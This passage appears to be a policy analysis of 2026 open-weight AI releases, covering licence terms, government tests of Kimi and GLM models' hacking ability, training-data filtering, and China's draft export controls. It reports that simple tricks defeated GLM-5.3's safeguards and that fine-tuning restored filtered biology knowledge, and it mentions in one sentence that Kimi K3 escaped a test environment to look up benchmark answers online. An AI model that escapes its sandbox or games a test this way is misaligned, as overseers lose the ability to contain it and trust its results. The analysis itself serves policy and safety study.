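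Hosting companies are the easiest users to hold to a licence because they advertise the models they offer. Many also have lawyers, investors and a reputation to protect, and they want early access to the developer's next model. A licence restriction on hosts can therefore work without a lawsuit. Restrictions on internal use are harder to enforce because outsiders can't see which model a company uses.

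The coding company Cursor showed how the weaker rule on credits works in practice. In March 2026 it launched Composer 2 without mentioning that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5. Cursor acknowledged the source after a user found Kimi's name in the model's technical identifier. Its monthly revenue was far above the $20 million at which K2.5's licence requires a visible credit, and Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) discusses whether Cursor had complied. Moonshot probably gained more from the publicity than it would have from winning in court. It did not sue, but congratulated Cursor and said the company had access through an authorised hosting partner.

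Unclear terms can also deter more companies than the developer intended. M3's licence lets any small company use the model commercially, yet NVIDIA's *MiniMax-M3* describes it as "ready for non-commercial use". A user on MiniMax's discussion page complained that the definition of commercial use, read strictly, covers almost everything. MiniMax has since begun selling licences that settle the question for some companies. Comfy's *MiniMax commercial licensing* offers them to companies above the threshold in the licence for MiniMax's music model, at prices it does not publish.

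### Whether a stricter licence leads to closure

Alderson treats stricter licences and closed models as one trend, and warns that most of the best open-weight models could disappear within a year or so. If they were one trend, a new revenue threshold in a licence would be an early sign that the developer was about to stop releasing weights.

There is little evidence for this so far. Stability published Stable Diffusion 3.5 after the dispute over version 3. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months after it introduced its gate, and MiniMax has published two large models since it banned commercial use of M2.7. Among the companies that added a gate, only Alibaba withheld its next flagship soon afterwards, and it had also kept all its earlier Max models closed.

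Developers have also closed models without tightening their licences first. Meta's licence was not becoming much stricter before the company closed Muse Spark, and Mistral launched the closed Medium 3 a little over three months after promising to use Apache 2.0 more widely. The payment terms added to licences in 2026 are only a few months old, however, and a developer that fails to collect money through them may yet close its next model.

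A developer is more likely to gate a model than close it when it mainly fears that other hosts will undercut it. With a gate, it can collect part of those hosts' income and keep the outside developers, publicity and extra computing power that an open release brings. This works less well for a model that customers would pay a high price to use, because some of them could download it and run it themselves. Meta divided its models along these lines in October 2026. It gated Muse Spark Open, and Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta kept the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary.

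## Moonshot and Z.ai release models with hacking ability

Most of the licence changes of 2026 were about money, so three releases in the second half of the year are a better test of whether a model's dangerous abilities can stop a developer from publishing its weights. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July and of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and Z.ai published those of GLM-5.3 in August. Government institutes tested all three and found each to be the best open-weight model at hacking they had measured up to then. Neither company held its weights back for more than two weeks, though both took precautions with their later models.

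| Model | Announced in 2026 | Weights published | Wait | Precaution against hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 27 July | 11 days | None that stopped government testers |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | 28 August | 14 days | Extra safety tests, with selected security partners |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October | 4 November | 12 days | Removal of security-related material from later training |

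### Testing Kimi K3 before the weights came out

Moonshot first offered K3 only as a hosted service, so governments had eleven days to test it before anyone could download it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it together and published their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before the weights were due.

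The institutes used two main tests. The first, Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model receives a known flaw and tries to write an exploit, code that uses the flaw to take control of a machine. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the benchmark gives credit for progress across 16 capabilities. The highest is arbitrary code execution, the ability to run any program on the target.

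The second test was an attack on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
| Average steps completed in the network attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

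Shen (2026) reports the American average on ExploitBench in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, and notes that the institutes did not name the models. K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, while the best models achieved it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. K3 did complete the whole network attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the most capable closed models.

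The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, but ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on. K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. The gap between K3 and the closed models in what criminals could use was therefore smaller than the difference in scores.

However, the simulated network was an easy target. It had no defenders, there was no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers had built in a route to the end. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. They also ran fewer tests than usual because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

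Moonshot published K3's weights on schedule, according to Callahan's *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback’* (2026). It could easily defend the release because the assessment had found K3 well behind models already on sale. The release therefore shows only that moderate hacking skill was not enough to stop Moonshot from publishing the weights.

### Z.ai delays GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 is a more telling case because Z.ai itself raised the concern. When it launched the model on 14 August, Z.ai withheld the weights, saying that hacking skills had improved faster than expected during post-training, the stage in which a developer trains a text predictor to carry out tasks. Selected security partners would examine the model first. Z.ai published the weights two weeks later, after what it described as additional safety evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026).

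*GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists the scores from Z.ai's model card. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5, up from 77.2 for GLM-5.2. That put it slightly ahead of two leading closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into attacks, it scored 54.4, more than double GLM-5.2's 24.4 but still behind both closed models.

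Outside testers broadly confirmed this after the release. CAISI reported on 17 September that GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model at hacking that it had evaluated, and about four months behind the American frontier, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to develop exploits was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). The security firm Irregular tested it on 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for any openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

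The most critical assessment, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered in April too dangerous for general release. GLM-5.3 produced a complete working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, but the same tricks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

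Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits when customers distrust open models. However, its capability results agree with CAISI's, because Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, four months before GLM-5.3's launch. Its finding about safeguards matters mainly for people who use GLM-5.3 through someone else's service, because anyone running their own copy can remove the safeguards.

Z.ai's two-week delay gave defenders little time to prepare. Their earlier work with Anthropic's Mythos Preview may have done more to prepare the world for GLM-5.3. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. That work had been going on for over four months when Z.ai published its weights.

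The delay lost Z.ai two weeks of publicity as the maker of a leading open-weight model. It also brought the usual commercial benefit of a delay, since rival companies could not yet host the model. The published weights kept the skills that had worried the company. Dangerous ability therefore probably led to the extra testing, but it did not change Z.ai's decision to release.

### A security review for very large companies

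Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 allows anyone to run the model, modify it and sell products based on it. Organisations with revenue above $10 billion need a security review only if they want to offer GLM-5.3 to outsiders as a model service.

Z.ai's condition is an odd way to prevent hacking because it covers a handful of the world's biggest cloud companies, which already have security teams and can close a customer's account. It leaves out small hosts, which have fewer staff to watch for abuse. One possible reason for the condition is that a large host can serve many more attackers at once. Z.ai may also have wanted some control over the companies most able to take its customers.

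OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Because their models are closed, they can keep that requirement for as long as they like. Z.ai could usefully check who had access for only two weeks, because the weights then became public.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on 23 October. It built the model on K3 and gave it far more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. In its launch post, Moonshot promised to release the full weights "by Nov 4".

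*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot's model got steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as post-training continued. Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related text in the general material used midway through training and to security tasks among the reinforcement learning exercises. For the open release, it removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

Moonshot then tested the resulting model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel and the web tool Node.js, with the software's usual protections turned on. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives the scores for two other open models.

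| Model | Share of flaws exploited |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

Hacking ability rose by almost 48 percentage points from K3 to K3.1 Pro, even though Moonshot had removed some material. The removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement. Most of the remaining gain probably came from general training in programming and long tasks, which Moonshot could not remove without making the model worse at what customers pay for.

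Even the 9.5-point reduction is uncertain. Moonshot has not published the test, so outsiders cannot repeat it. All four scores are also consistent with a test of just 21 flaws, of which the models exploited 19, 18, 17 and 7. If the test is that small, the model exploited two fewer flaws without the material, a difference that could easily be chance.

Moonshot said it only wanted to avoid an open model extending the frontier of hacking ability, and argued that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It added that defenders also need capable models, for instance to check old code that nobody reviews. By Moonshot's figures, the removal took K3.1 Pro from just ahead of DeepSeek's open model to just behind it. That meets the goal, but on a test of 21 flaws, each of those gaps would be a single flaw.

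UK AISI later tested the published model and reported on 8 December, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that K3.1 Pro did about as well as Anthropic's June model, Mythos 5, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. No open-weight model had reached that level before. On one network, K3.1 Pro completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Neither model could complete the attack on the institute's hardest network. K3.1 Pro did not refuse any of the tasks.

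These results support Moonshot's claim to be some months behind the best closed models, but also show how little protection that gap gives. In July, UK AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. It thinks the gap has held since then. Over the same period, the best open-weight models went from struggling with an undefended network to sometimes defeating one with up-to-date antivirus software.

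Nobody appears to have published a test of whether fine-tuning can restore the hacking ability Moonshot removed from K3.1 Pro. Moonshot's unfiltered version, trained from the same base model with the company's own data and computing power, scored only 9.5 points higher, which gives a rough idea of how much there is to regain. Restoring the ability would make little difference to an attacker, because the released model already has most of it.

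### Whether export rules caused the twelve-day wait

A week before Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro, Chinese ministries proposed new export controls on AI, including a ban on exporting technology for generating malicious code and restrictions on technology for finding software flaws. They also introduced an interim duty to register certain exports in advance. Moonshot may have needed the twelve days to deal with officials.

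The earlier release of K3 makes this unlikely. Moonshot took eleven days to publish those weights in July, three months before the proposal. On the day it launched K3.1 Pro, it also gave a latest date for releasing the weights, which would have been risky if the date depended on an official's decision. The commerce ministry explained that the controls would not cover technology already public through open-source releases. It is less clear whether they would cover a model not yet published, so Moonshot may still have asked for advice.

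A short wait helps Moonshot in any case, partly because it gives hardware makers time to prepare. Huawei had already announced that its chips could run the model when TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release.

Government pressure is a more plausible reason for the removal of hacking material. The White House had accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips, and K3 drew more criticism in August for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot could hardly have retrained and tested a large model in the week after the Chinese proposal, but it might have known the proposal was coming. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) connects the change to wider fears of AI-powered attacks. Moonshot would have done much the same thing whether it was worried about misuse or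 about regulators.

### Why hacking ability did not stop either company

In 2026, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected defenders, while Z.ai published a model with nearly the same success rate on ExploitBench less than five months later. Anthropic already sold all its models through its own services, so restricting one fitted its business. Z.ai and Moonshot had built their reputations on open weights and were competing with each other and with DeepSeek. A developer's business seems to have determined whether it would release a model, and the danger influenced what it did before release.

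Both companies could also cite another developer's model to justify a release, as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss. Moonshot compared K3.1 Pro with closed models, and it knew that V4.1-Flash would remain available even if it withheld K3.1 Pro. OpenAI's researchers had acknowledged a weakness in this argument, that each release raises the baseline for the next, and Moonshot's scores illustrate it. On Moonshot's own test, the score of its best open model rose from 33% to 81% in about three months while the company kept to the same principle.

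Neither case rules out a higher threshold at which a developer would stop releasing weights. K3.1 Pro still failed UK AISI's hardest test, and no Chinese developer has yet had an open-weight candidate clearly better at hacking than every closed model. Moonshot's stated principle would count against releasing such a model. The closest Moonshot came to having one was the unfiltered K3.1 Pro, and it responded by changing the model.

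### Thinking Machines' two questions

Thinking Machines, an American start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, proposed a stricter standard on 31 July, soon after releasing the open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the company asks whether the model is safe and whether the "ecosystem" is ready for it, meaning that organisations can fix their systems in time, catch attacks in progress and use AI for defence.

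Defenders learn by working with capable models, but each person who gets access might also misuse them. Thinking Machines therefore suggests widening access in stages, starting, for example, with a monitored API, fine-tuning on the developer's own servers, or access for vetted defenders. Each stage should begin only when the evidence supports it. A model too risky to publish today might be safe to publish later, once people have fixed the flaws it could exploit.

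Thinking Machines ran internal tests on Inkling for weapons, hacking and other misuse. It also gave four outside organisations early access: Scale AI looked at general misuse, Handshake AI at vulnerable users, FAR.AI at weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research at whether the model might deceive or sabotage its users. Thinking Machines also fine-tuned the models to find out how dangerous they could become. It concluded that releasing them was unlikely to add much to the risk that existing open-weight models already posed.

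This decision was easier than Z.ai's or Moonshot's because neither Inkling model was at the frontier. The company acknowledged that staying behind the frontier is important "but not sufficient", since a model that is easier to run or customise can give more people the same ability.

Judged by these two questions, Moonshot focused mainly on the model, removing training material but giving defenders no special head start. Z.ai focused mainly on preparing others for the release. It gave selected partners a head start but left the model's abilities largely as they were. Neither company showed that the wider world was ready. Thinking Machines has not yet had to apply its standard to a model that would severely test it.

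### Where filtering works in language models

Thinking Machines calls removing dangerous knowledge through training data "an active research question". If it worked well, a developer could release a strong model without its most dangerous skills, so dangerous ability would be a weaker reason to stop releasing weights.

The best evidence in favour comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on text without material relevant to biological weapons. An automatic filter flagged documents containing suspicious terms, and in one version a model then checked those documents to avoid discarding harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1% to the training compute.

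The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered models on tests of dangerous biology knowledge and about as well on everything else the researchers tested. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning. Filtering gives less protection when a model can search the web, because the model can still use dangerous information it finds there.

Other experiments found smaller effects or, like OpenAI's with gpt-oss, no clear effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Anthropic researchers reported cutting a model's lead over random guessing by about a third on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model kept its ability in mathematics and programming.

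The differences partly reflect how much material each team removed, and how early. O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the beginning of training, whereas Moonshot started with K3, left its earlier training unchanged, and removed material only from the later stages. The subject also matters, because much of the knowledge needed for a biological weapon consists of specialised facts that a model is unlikely to work out alone. Writing an exploit depends on understanding how programs behave, which a good programming model must learn anyway. Moonshot's result is what one would expect if hacking is mostly programming used for a different purpose.

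### Filtering in ESM3 and Evo 2

Developers of biology models have gone further with filtering. These models learn from proteins or DNA much as language models learn from text. Scientists use them to predict what a mutation does or to design new molecules. The main fear is that someone could use them to make a virus more harmful.

The American start-up EvolutionaryScale introduced the protein model ESM3 in June 2024. It built versions with up to 98 billion parameters but published the weights of only the smallest, with 1.4 billion, for non-commercial use. Before training that version, it removed viral proteins and proteins on the US government's list of dangerous pathogens and toxins from the training data. As the company intended, the published model predicted the effects of mutations poorly for viral proteins but well for other proteins.

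The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, and its partners released Evo 2, a DNA model with up to 40 billion parameters, in February 2025. They trained it on over nine trillion letters of genetic code, leaving out viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. They kept viruses that infect only bacteria, which doctors may be able to use against resistant infections. Evo 2 did little better than chance at predicting the effects of mutations in proteins from human viruses.

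Arc published the largest version of Evo 2 along with its code and training data, while EvolutionaryScale kept its larger models for paying users and partners. Both had filtered out similar material because of similar fears. Their finances probably explain most of the difference, since EvolutionaryScale is a start-up that has to earn money from its best model and Arc is a non-profit.

Filtering has proved less durable in these models than in the language models of *Deep Ignorance*. James Black, Moritz Hanke and colleagues found in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025) that further training restored some of Evo 2's ability with human viruses, including viruses not included in that training. The recovered ability was weak. The model scored 0.6 at identifying coronavirus mutations that evade immunity, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect result is 1.

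Boyi Wei, Zora Che and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), finding that fine-tuning could sometimes restore the missing knowledge quickly. The filtered models already contained some useful signals about viruses before fine-tuning, presumably because viruses share much of their biology with the organisms in the training data. Removing the most dangerous examples does not remove the general patterns behind them, which is also why K3.1 Pro remained so good at hacking.

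## China's export rules for large models

China's government has long encouraged its AI companies to share their models, but in 2026 it also began to treat the strongest ones as technology to protect. On 16 October it proposed export controls with a size limit that Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max both exceed. The proposal is lenient towards open releases, and Chinese developers have published models above the limit since then. But it gives officials advance notice of such releases, and they could later turn this notice step into a barrier to release.

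### Why Beijing has favoured open weights

Beijing's main practical reason for allowing open releases is probably a shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% as much as the United States, which put it two years behind (Cheung and Wang, 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*). In 2025, America's four biggest technology companies put at least $350 billion into AI, while comparable Chinese companies put in less than $40 billion. China cannot close that gap quickly, but when its companies publish a model, developers elsewhere improve it and run it on their own machines.

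Open weights also help Chinese chipmakers. Liang estimated that it takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's, and Nvidia also has the advantage of CUDA, the software most AI developers are used to. A chipmaker that has a model's weights can adapt its chips and software to that model directly, and American controls on chip exports do not restrict this work.

Beijing wants influence in developing countries too. In July 2026, 29 countries signed up as founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai body that aims to improve poorer countries' access to AI. China can offer these countries free models immediately. The legal scholar Zhang Huibin argues that countries that adopt the models will also "naturally accept" the technical standards that come with them.

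China's government, banks and armed forces can run a downloaded model offline on secret data. If they relied on a foreign service, their data would leave the country and the provider could cut them off. A closed Chinese service would keep the data in China, but its owner could still withdraw the service. Cheung and Wang conclude that open weights suit Beijing's idea of national security, which includes economic development and independence from foreign suppliers.

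Chinese companies have had their own reasons to publish weights, so Beijing has rarely needed to push them. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, said the company's flagship model was closed in 2024, but its leaders changed their minds after DeepSeek released R1 and they saw that an open model could make a company famous and still bring in some income. Li added that Z.ai could not enter the American market otherwise, because customers there would not accept a Chinese company's API.

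### What could change Beijing's mind

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a ban. The strongest models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware, and anyone who used one to organise a protest would still have to reach people through platforms that verify identities and monitor users. He thinks attacks on Chinese computer systems are a more plausible reason for one. Beijing could have stopped the release of Kimi K3, so he infers that officials did not find the risk unacceptable at that point.

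A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that officials had another reason to stay calm, because few people have enough computing power to run the largest Chinese models on a scale that would threaten China. The United States does, but it already has stronger models of its own. This argument works only while China is behind. If a Chinese developer took the lead, publishing the weights would give American companies and agencies a stronger model than they had. The argument also weakens as the models need less computing power to run.

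Some Chinese scholars want limits based on specific dangers. Huang Li has proposed a list of models whose weights developers may not publish, including those that could help someone make the components of biological or chemical weapons or find weaknesses in computer systems. If applied strictly, the condition on computer systems might have prevented developers from publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

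### From a court roundtable to a proposal

In May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels of control at a roundtable on open-source technology held by the Intellectual Property Court of China's Supreme People's Court. Developers would only have to file a notice for basic, general-purpose technology. Strategic and frontier technology would need a security assessment and face substantive export controls. Developers would in principle not publish technology at the core of national security, or would do so only within strict limits. The proposal was Chen's own and not the court's policy, but by late July the state broadcaster was explaining the same logic to a general audience through a commentary account it runs.

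Reuters reported on 7 July that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. According to Nusca (2026), in *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models*, the participants discussed limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, open and closed, including some unreleased ones. They also discussed who may invest in Chinese AI start-ups, and whether to treat leaks or theft of AI technology as a national security offence. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* says the talks began in June and stresses that officials had decided nothing.

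Xi Jinping called to "encourage open source and openness" in a speech on AI ten days after the Reuters report. Webster notes that the phrase goes back to a 2017 government plan, written before anyone had built a large language model, so it was not much of a new promise. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights ten days after the speech, so whatever officials had told companies in private did not amount to a general ban.

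The attempted sale of Manus may have influenced the eventual rules more than any open model did. Manus, a start-up known for an AI agent developed in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in the summer of 2025. That December, Meta announced it would buy Manus for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. China's planning agency prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and in August Manus said it was independent again. The magazine writer 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, considers the case an important push towards the October proposal. That would help explain why the proposal deals much more with ownership and licensing than with downloads.

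### The draft catalogue and the duty already in force

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In Announcement No. 48 of 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to it (商务部, 2026). Of these, 23 concern AI and the rest concern medicine and solar power. The ministries would prohibit the export of 14 of the 40 and require a licence to export the other 26. They invited comments until 15 November. The changes apply only once the ministries bring a revised catalogue into force.

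One part took effect on the day of the announcement. Until the revised catalogue replaces this interim rule, companies must register on a ministry website before they export any technology on the draft list. They must do so when they:

- transfer ownership of the technology abroad
- license technology from China for use abroad
- come under the ownership or control of a foreign party
- export in some other way for which the ministry has told them to register.

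Exporters must judge for themselves whether the draft list covers their technology, including in exports they have begun but not completed. They must state the technology's sender, recipient, destination country and purpose, and how much they expect to be paid.

Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) points out that registering is not the same as getting a licence. The ministry wants to learn what companies are exporting, and it also cites preventing possible risks as a reason. It reserved the right to require registration in further cases, so officials can extend the requirement without rewriting the announcement.

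### Which models count as restricted

The draft restricts the core technology of a large model if the model meets any one of three tests:

- Its developer used at least 10^26 FLOP, or arithmetic operations, to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's ten best models on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

Of the two numerical limits, Chinese developers are likely to reach the one on parameters first. Most of their large models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, which keeps the training compute down. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations for each active parameter and each token of training text. Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active. Suppose Alibaba had trained it on 36 trillion tokens, the figure that 人民日报's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026) gives for Sea-Lion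 V4, a Singaporean model built on an open Qwen model. The total would be

6 × 95 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP,

or about a fifth of the limit. Alibaba would have needed roughly 175 trillion tokens to reach 10^26. The estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, which can add a lot, but it shows how a model can be well above one limit and well below the other.

The result of the ranking test is harder to predict. A model can drop out of the top ten within weeks as rivals release new ones, so the same weights might be restricted in October and unrestricted in December. A model that nobody outside the company has tried has no public ranking. Moonshot and Z.ai offered their recent models as a service for about two weeks before publishing the weights, which gave outsiders time to rank them. A developer that published the weights on launch day could argue that its model was not yet in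 anyone's top ten.

The draft also sets separate rules based on training data. China's Data Security Law of 2021 gives the strictest protection to "core data", which covers matters such as national security and the foundations of the economy. "Important data" is a broader category of sensitive information. The draft would prohibit exports of models that a company trained on core data and then offered as a service. It would restrict exports of any model trained on important data, whatever its size. A developer could reduce its legal risk by keeping both kinds of data out of any model it hopes to publish.

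The draft also prohibits the export of technology for generating malicious code and restricts the export of technology for finding software flaws. It is unclear how these rules would apply to a general model that is good at hacking. If officials decided that such a model contained the prohibited technology, its developer could not get a licence even for an open release. Such a decision might become a more serious obstacle than the size limit, because hacking ability is hard to remove.

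### How the rules would treat four models

In 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), an official interview, a commerce ministry spokesperson said the ministries would control offering a restricted model abroad only if restricted technology moves from China to another country. This covers installing the model on machines abroad, though a company that uses its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence. Companies could still sell access through an API, app or website, or put a lightweight version on a user's device, without falling under the controls.

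The ministry did not say which existing models its tests would cover. 荣 has applied the tests to several, including the first three in this table, and the fourth is hypothetical.

| Model | Tests it meets | Weights | Probable treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 1.6 trillion parameters | Global top ten | Public, under the MIT licence | Exempt, because the technology is already public |
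| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion parameters | Size | Public since July 2026 | Exempt for the same reason |
| ERNIE 5.0, a closed Baidu model with over 2 trillion parameters | Size | Private | No licence needed to sell API access; licence needed to install it on a foreign customer's machines |
| An unreleased model with 4 trillion parameters | Size, and perhaps the others | Private | Registration before an open release now; a licence once the catalogue is in force |

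DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the easiest case. It is below the size limit, but 荣 reports that its ranking would still make it restricted. However, DeepSeek has already published the weights, and the announcement exempts technology that has entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers.

The same exemption should cover the published weights of Kimi K3. It would not cover anything Moonshot has kept to itself, such as training methods or unpublished versions. Moonshot's agreements with large hosting companies may need to be registered, because an American cloud company that pays Moonshot for permission to host K3 is licensing Chinese technology for use abroad. Moonshot could argue that the technology is already public and that the agreement only concerns money, but registering would be the cautious choice.

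Under the draft, Baidu could sell API access to ERNIE 5.0, a closed model, to customers anywhere without an export licence. But it would need Beijing's permission to install a copy on a foreign customer's own servers, for example those of a bank in Singapore.

The unreleased model is the most important case for predicting what developers will do. Under the interim rule, its developer would have to register before publishing the weights if the ministry treats publication as an export. Under the finished catalogue, the developer would also need a licence. Offering the same model only through an API would require neither registration nor a licence. The rules therefore slightly favour closed services over open weights, even though the government says it wants to encourage openness. How much this matters depends on how quickly and predictably officials approve open releases.

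### Whether a first open release is an export

A company could argue that publishing weights is not an export in the usual sense, because there is no buyer, contract or destination. It could also argue that once the files are online, the technology is in the public domain, which the rules do not cover. The registration form fits this view in one respect, because it has fields for a recipient, a country and an expected price, none of which a developer can sensibly give for a file that anyone may download.

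The ministry's statements weaken that argument. The exemption covers technology that has already entered the public domain, and an unpublished model has not. In the interview carried by CCTV News (央视新闻), the spokesperson mentioned open-sourcing AI technology separately, in a list of exports that would qualify for automatic licences and similar help. This suggests that the ministry treats open-sourcing as an export, since a company would not otherwise need an export licence for it. Letting people around the world use the weights under a licence can also count as licensing Chinese technology for use abroad, which requires registration.

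Token Runner reads the ministry's answer the same way and concludes that new open releases are not exempt. 荣 writes that open models will escape the rules, but is referring to models whose weights were already public, so the two readings are compatible. It is still unsettled how the ministry will word the final catalogue and what it will ask of developers in practice.

The spokesperson said the automatic licensing process would "basically" let companies export as soon as they report (即报即出), which might take a few days or less. Under China's existing technology trade regulations, officials have up to 30 working days, or about six weeks, to decide on an ordinary licence application. That is at least three times as long as Moonshot or Z.ai waited before publishing their recent models, and a developer could lose much of the attention that a new model attracts during an ordinary review.

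Even with near-automatic approval, officials would learn about a release before it happened and could ask questions about it. They could also delay a single application without announcing a new policy, and outsiders might never learn why the weights came late. The ministry says it will adjust the catalogue as technology develops and remove items that are no longer advanced. It could just as easily remove open-sourcing from the list of exports that get automatic licences.

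### What developers have done since October

According to Token Runner, MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October that it had completed the registration for some of its models, covering both open-source releases and licensing abroad. This is the company's own statement, but a listed company has good reason to be accurate when reporting to its exchange. MiniMax evidently thought that an open release might count as an export. It completed the registration within a week of the announcement, so the requirement did not delay it for long.

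Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro while the draft rules were open for comment. The model was above the size limit and had not been public when the ministries announced their proposal. MiniMax published M4, also above the limit, by early December, after the comment period had closed. Either release would have been a good opportunity for officials to block a large model if they had wanted to set an example.

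Official media remained enthusiastic. On 21 November, six days after comments closed, People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, published a long article on the success of Chinese open models and opened it with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It cited an industry ministry figure of more than 10 billion downloads worldwide. A party newspaper would probably not celebrate a particular release so prominently if the leadership regretted allowing it.

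Alibaba is the exception, having launched Qwen4-Max the day after comments closed and kept the weights private. The model meets the size test, and selling it through an API avoids the need for an export licence. But Alibaba had also kept most of its earlier Max models closed, so if the rules influenced its decision, they probably only made an option it already preferred slightly more convenient.

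### A clampdown or a protected route for open models

Beijing may be preparing to restrict open weights. Officials discussed limits on unreleased models in the summer, and by October they had proposed thresholds and started to register exports. Gradient Flow advised companies in July not to assume that every future Chinese model would be available worldwide with downloadable weights, and to keep a second supplier ready. Cheung and Wang argued in August that Beijing was moving towards the kind of tiered system Chen had proposed in May.

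The October draft resembles Chen's three levels. Most technology stays free to export, the largest models need a licence, and some especially sensitive technology cannot be exported. But the draft is much milder on frontier models. Chen wanted a security assessment and substantive controls before developers could publish them, whereas the ministry has promised nearly automatic approval for open releases.

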